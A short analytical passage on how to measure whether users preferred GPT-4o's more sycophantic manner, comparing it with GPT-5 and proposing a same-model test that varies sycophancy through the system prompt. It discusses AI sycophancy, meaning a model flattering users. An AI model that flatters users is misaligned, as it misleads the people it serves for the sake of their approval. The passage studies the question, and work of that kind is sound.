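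OpenAI has some of the missing data in its unpublished usage and satisfaction figures for GPT-4o and the less sycophantic GPT-5. Because GPT-5 was also more capable, these figures would not isolate the effect of sycophancy, but if usage fell even though the model was better, that would be strong evidence that users wanted GPT-4o's more sycophantic manner. A cleaner test would keep the same model and vary its sycophancy only through the system prompt.
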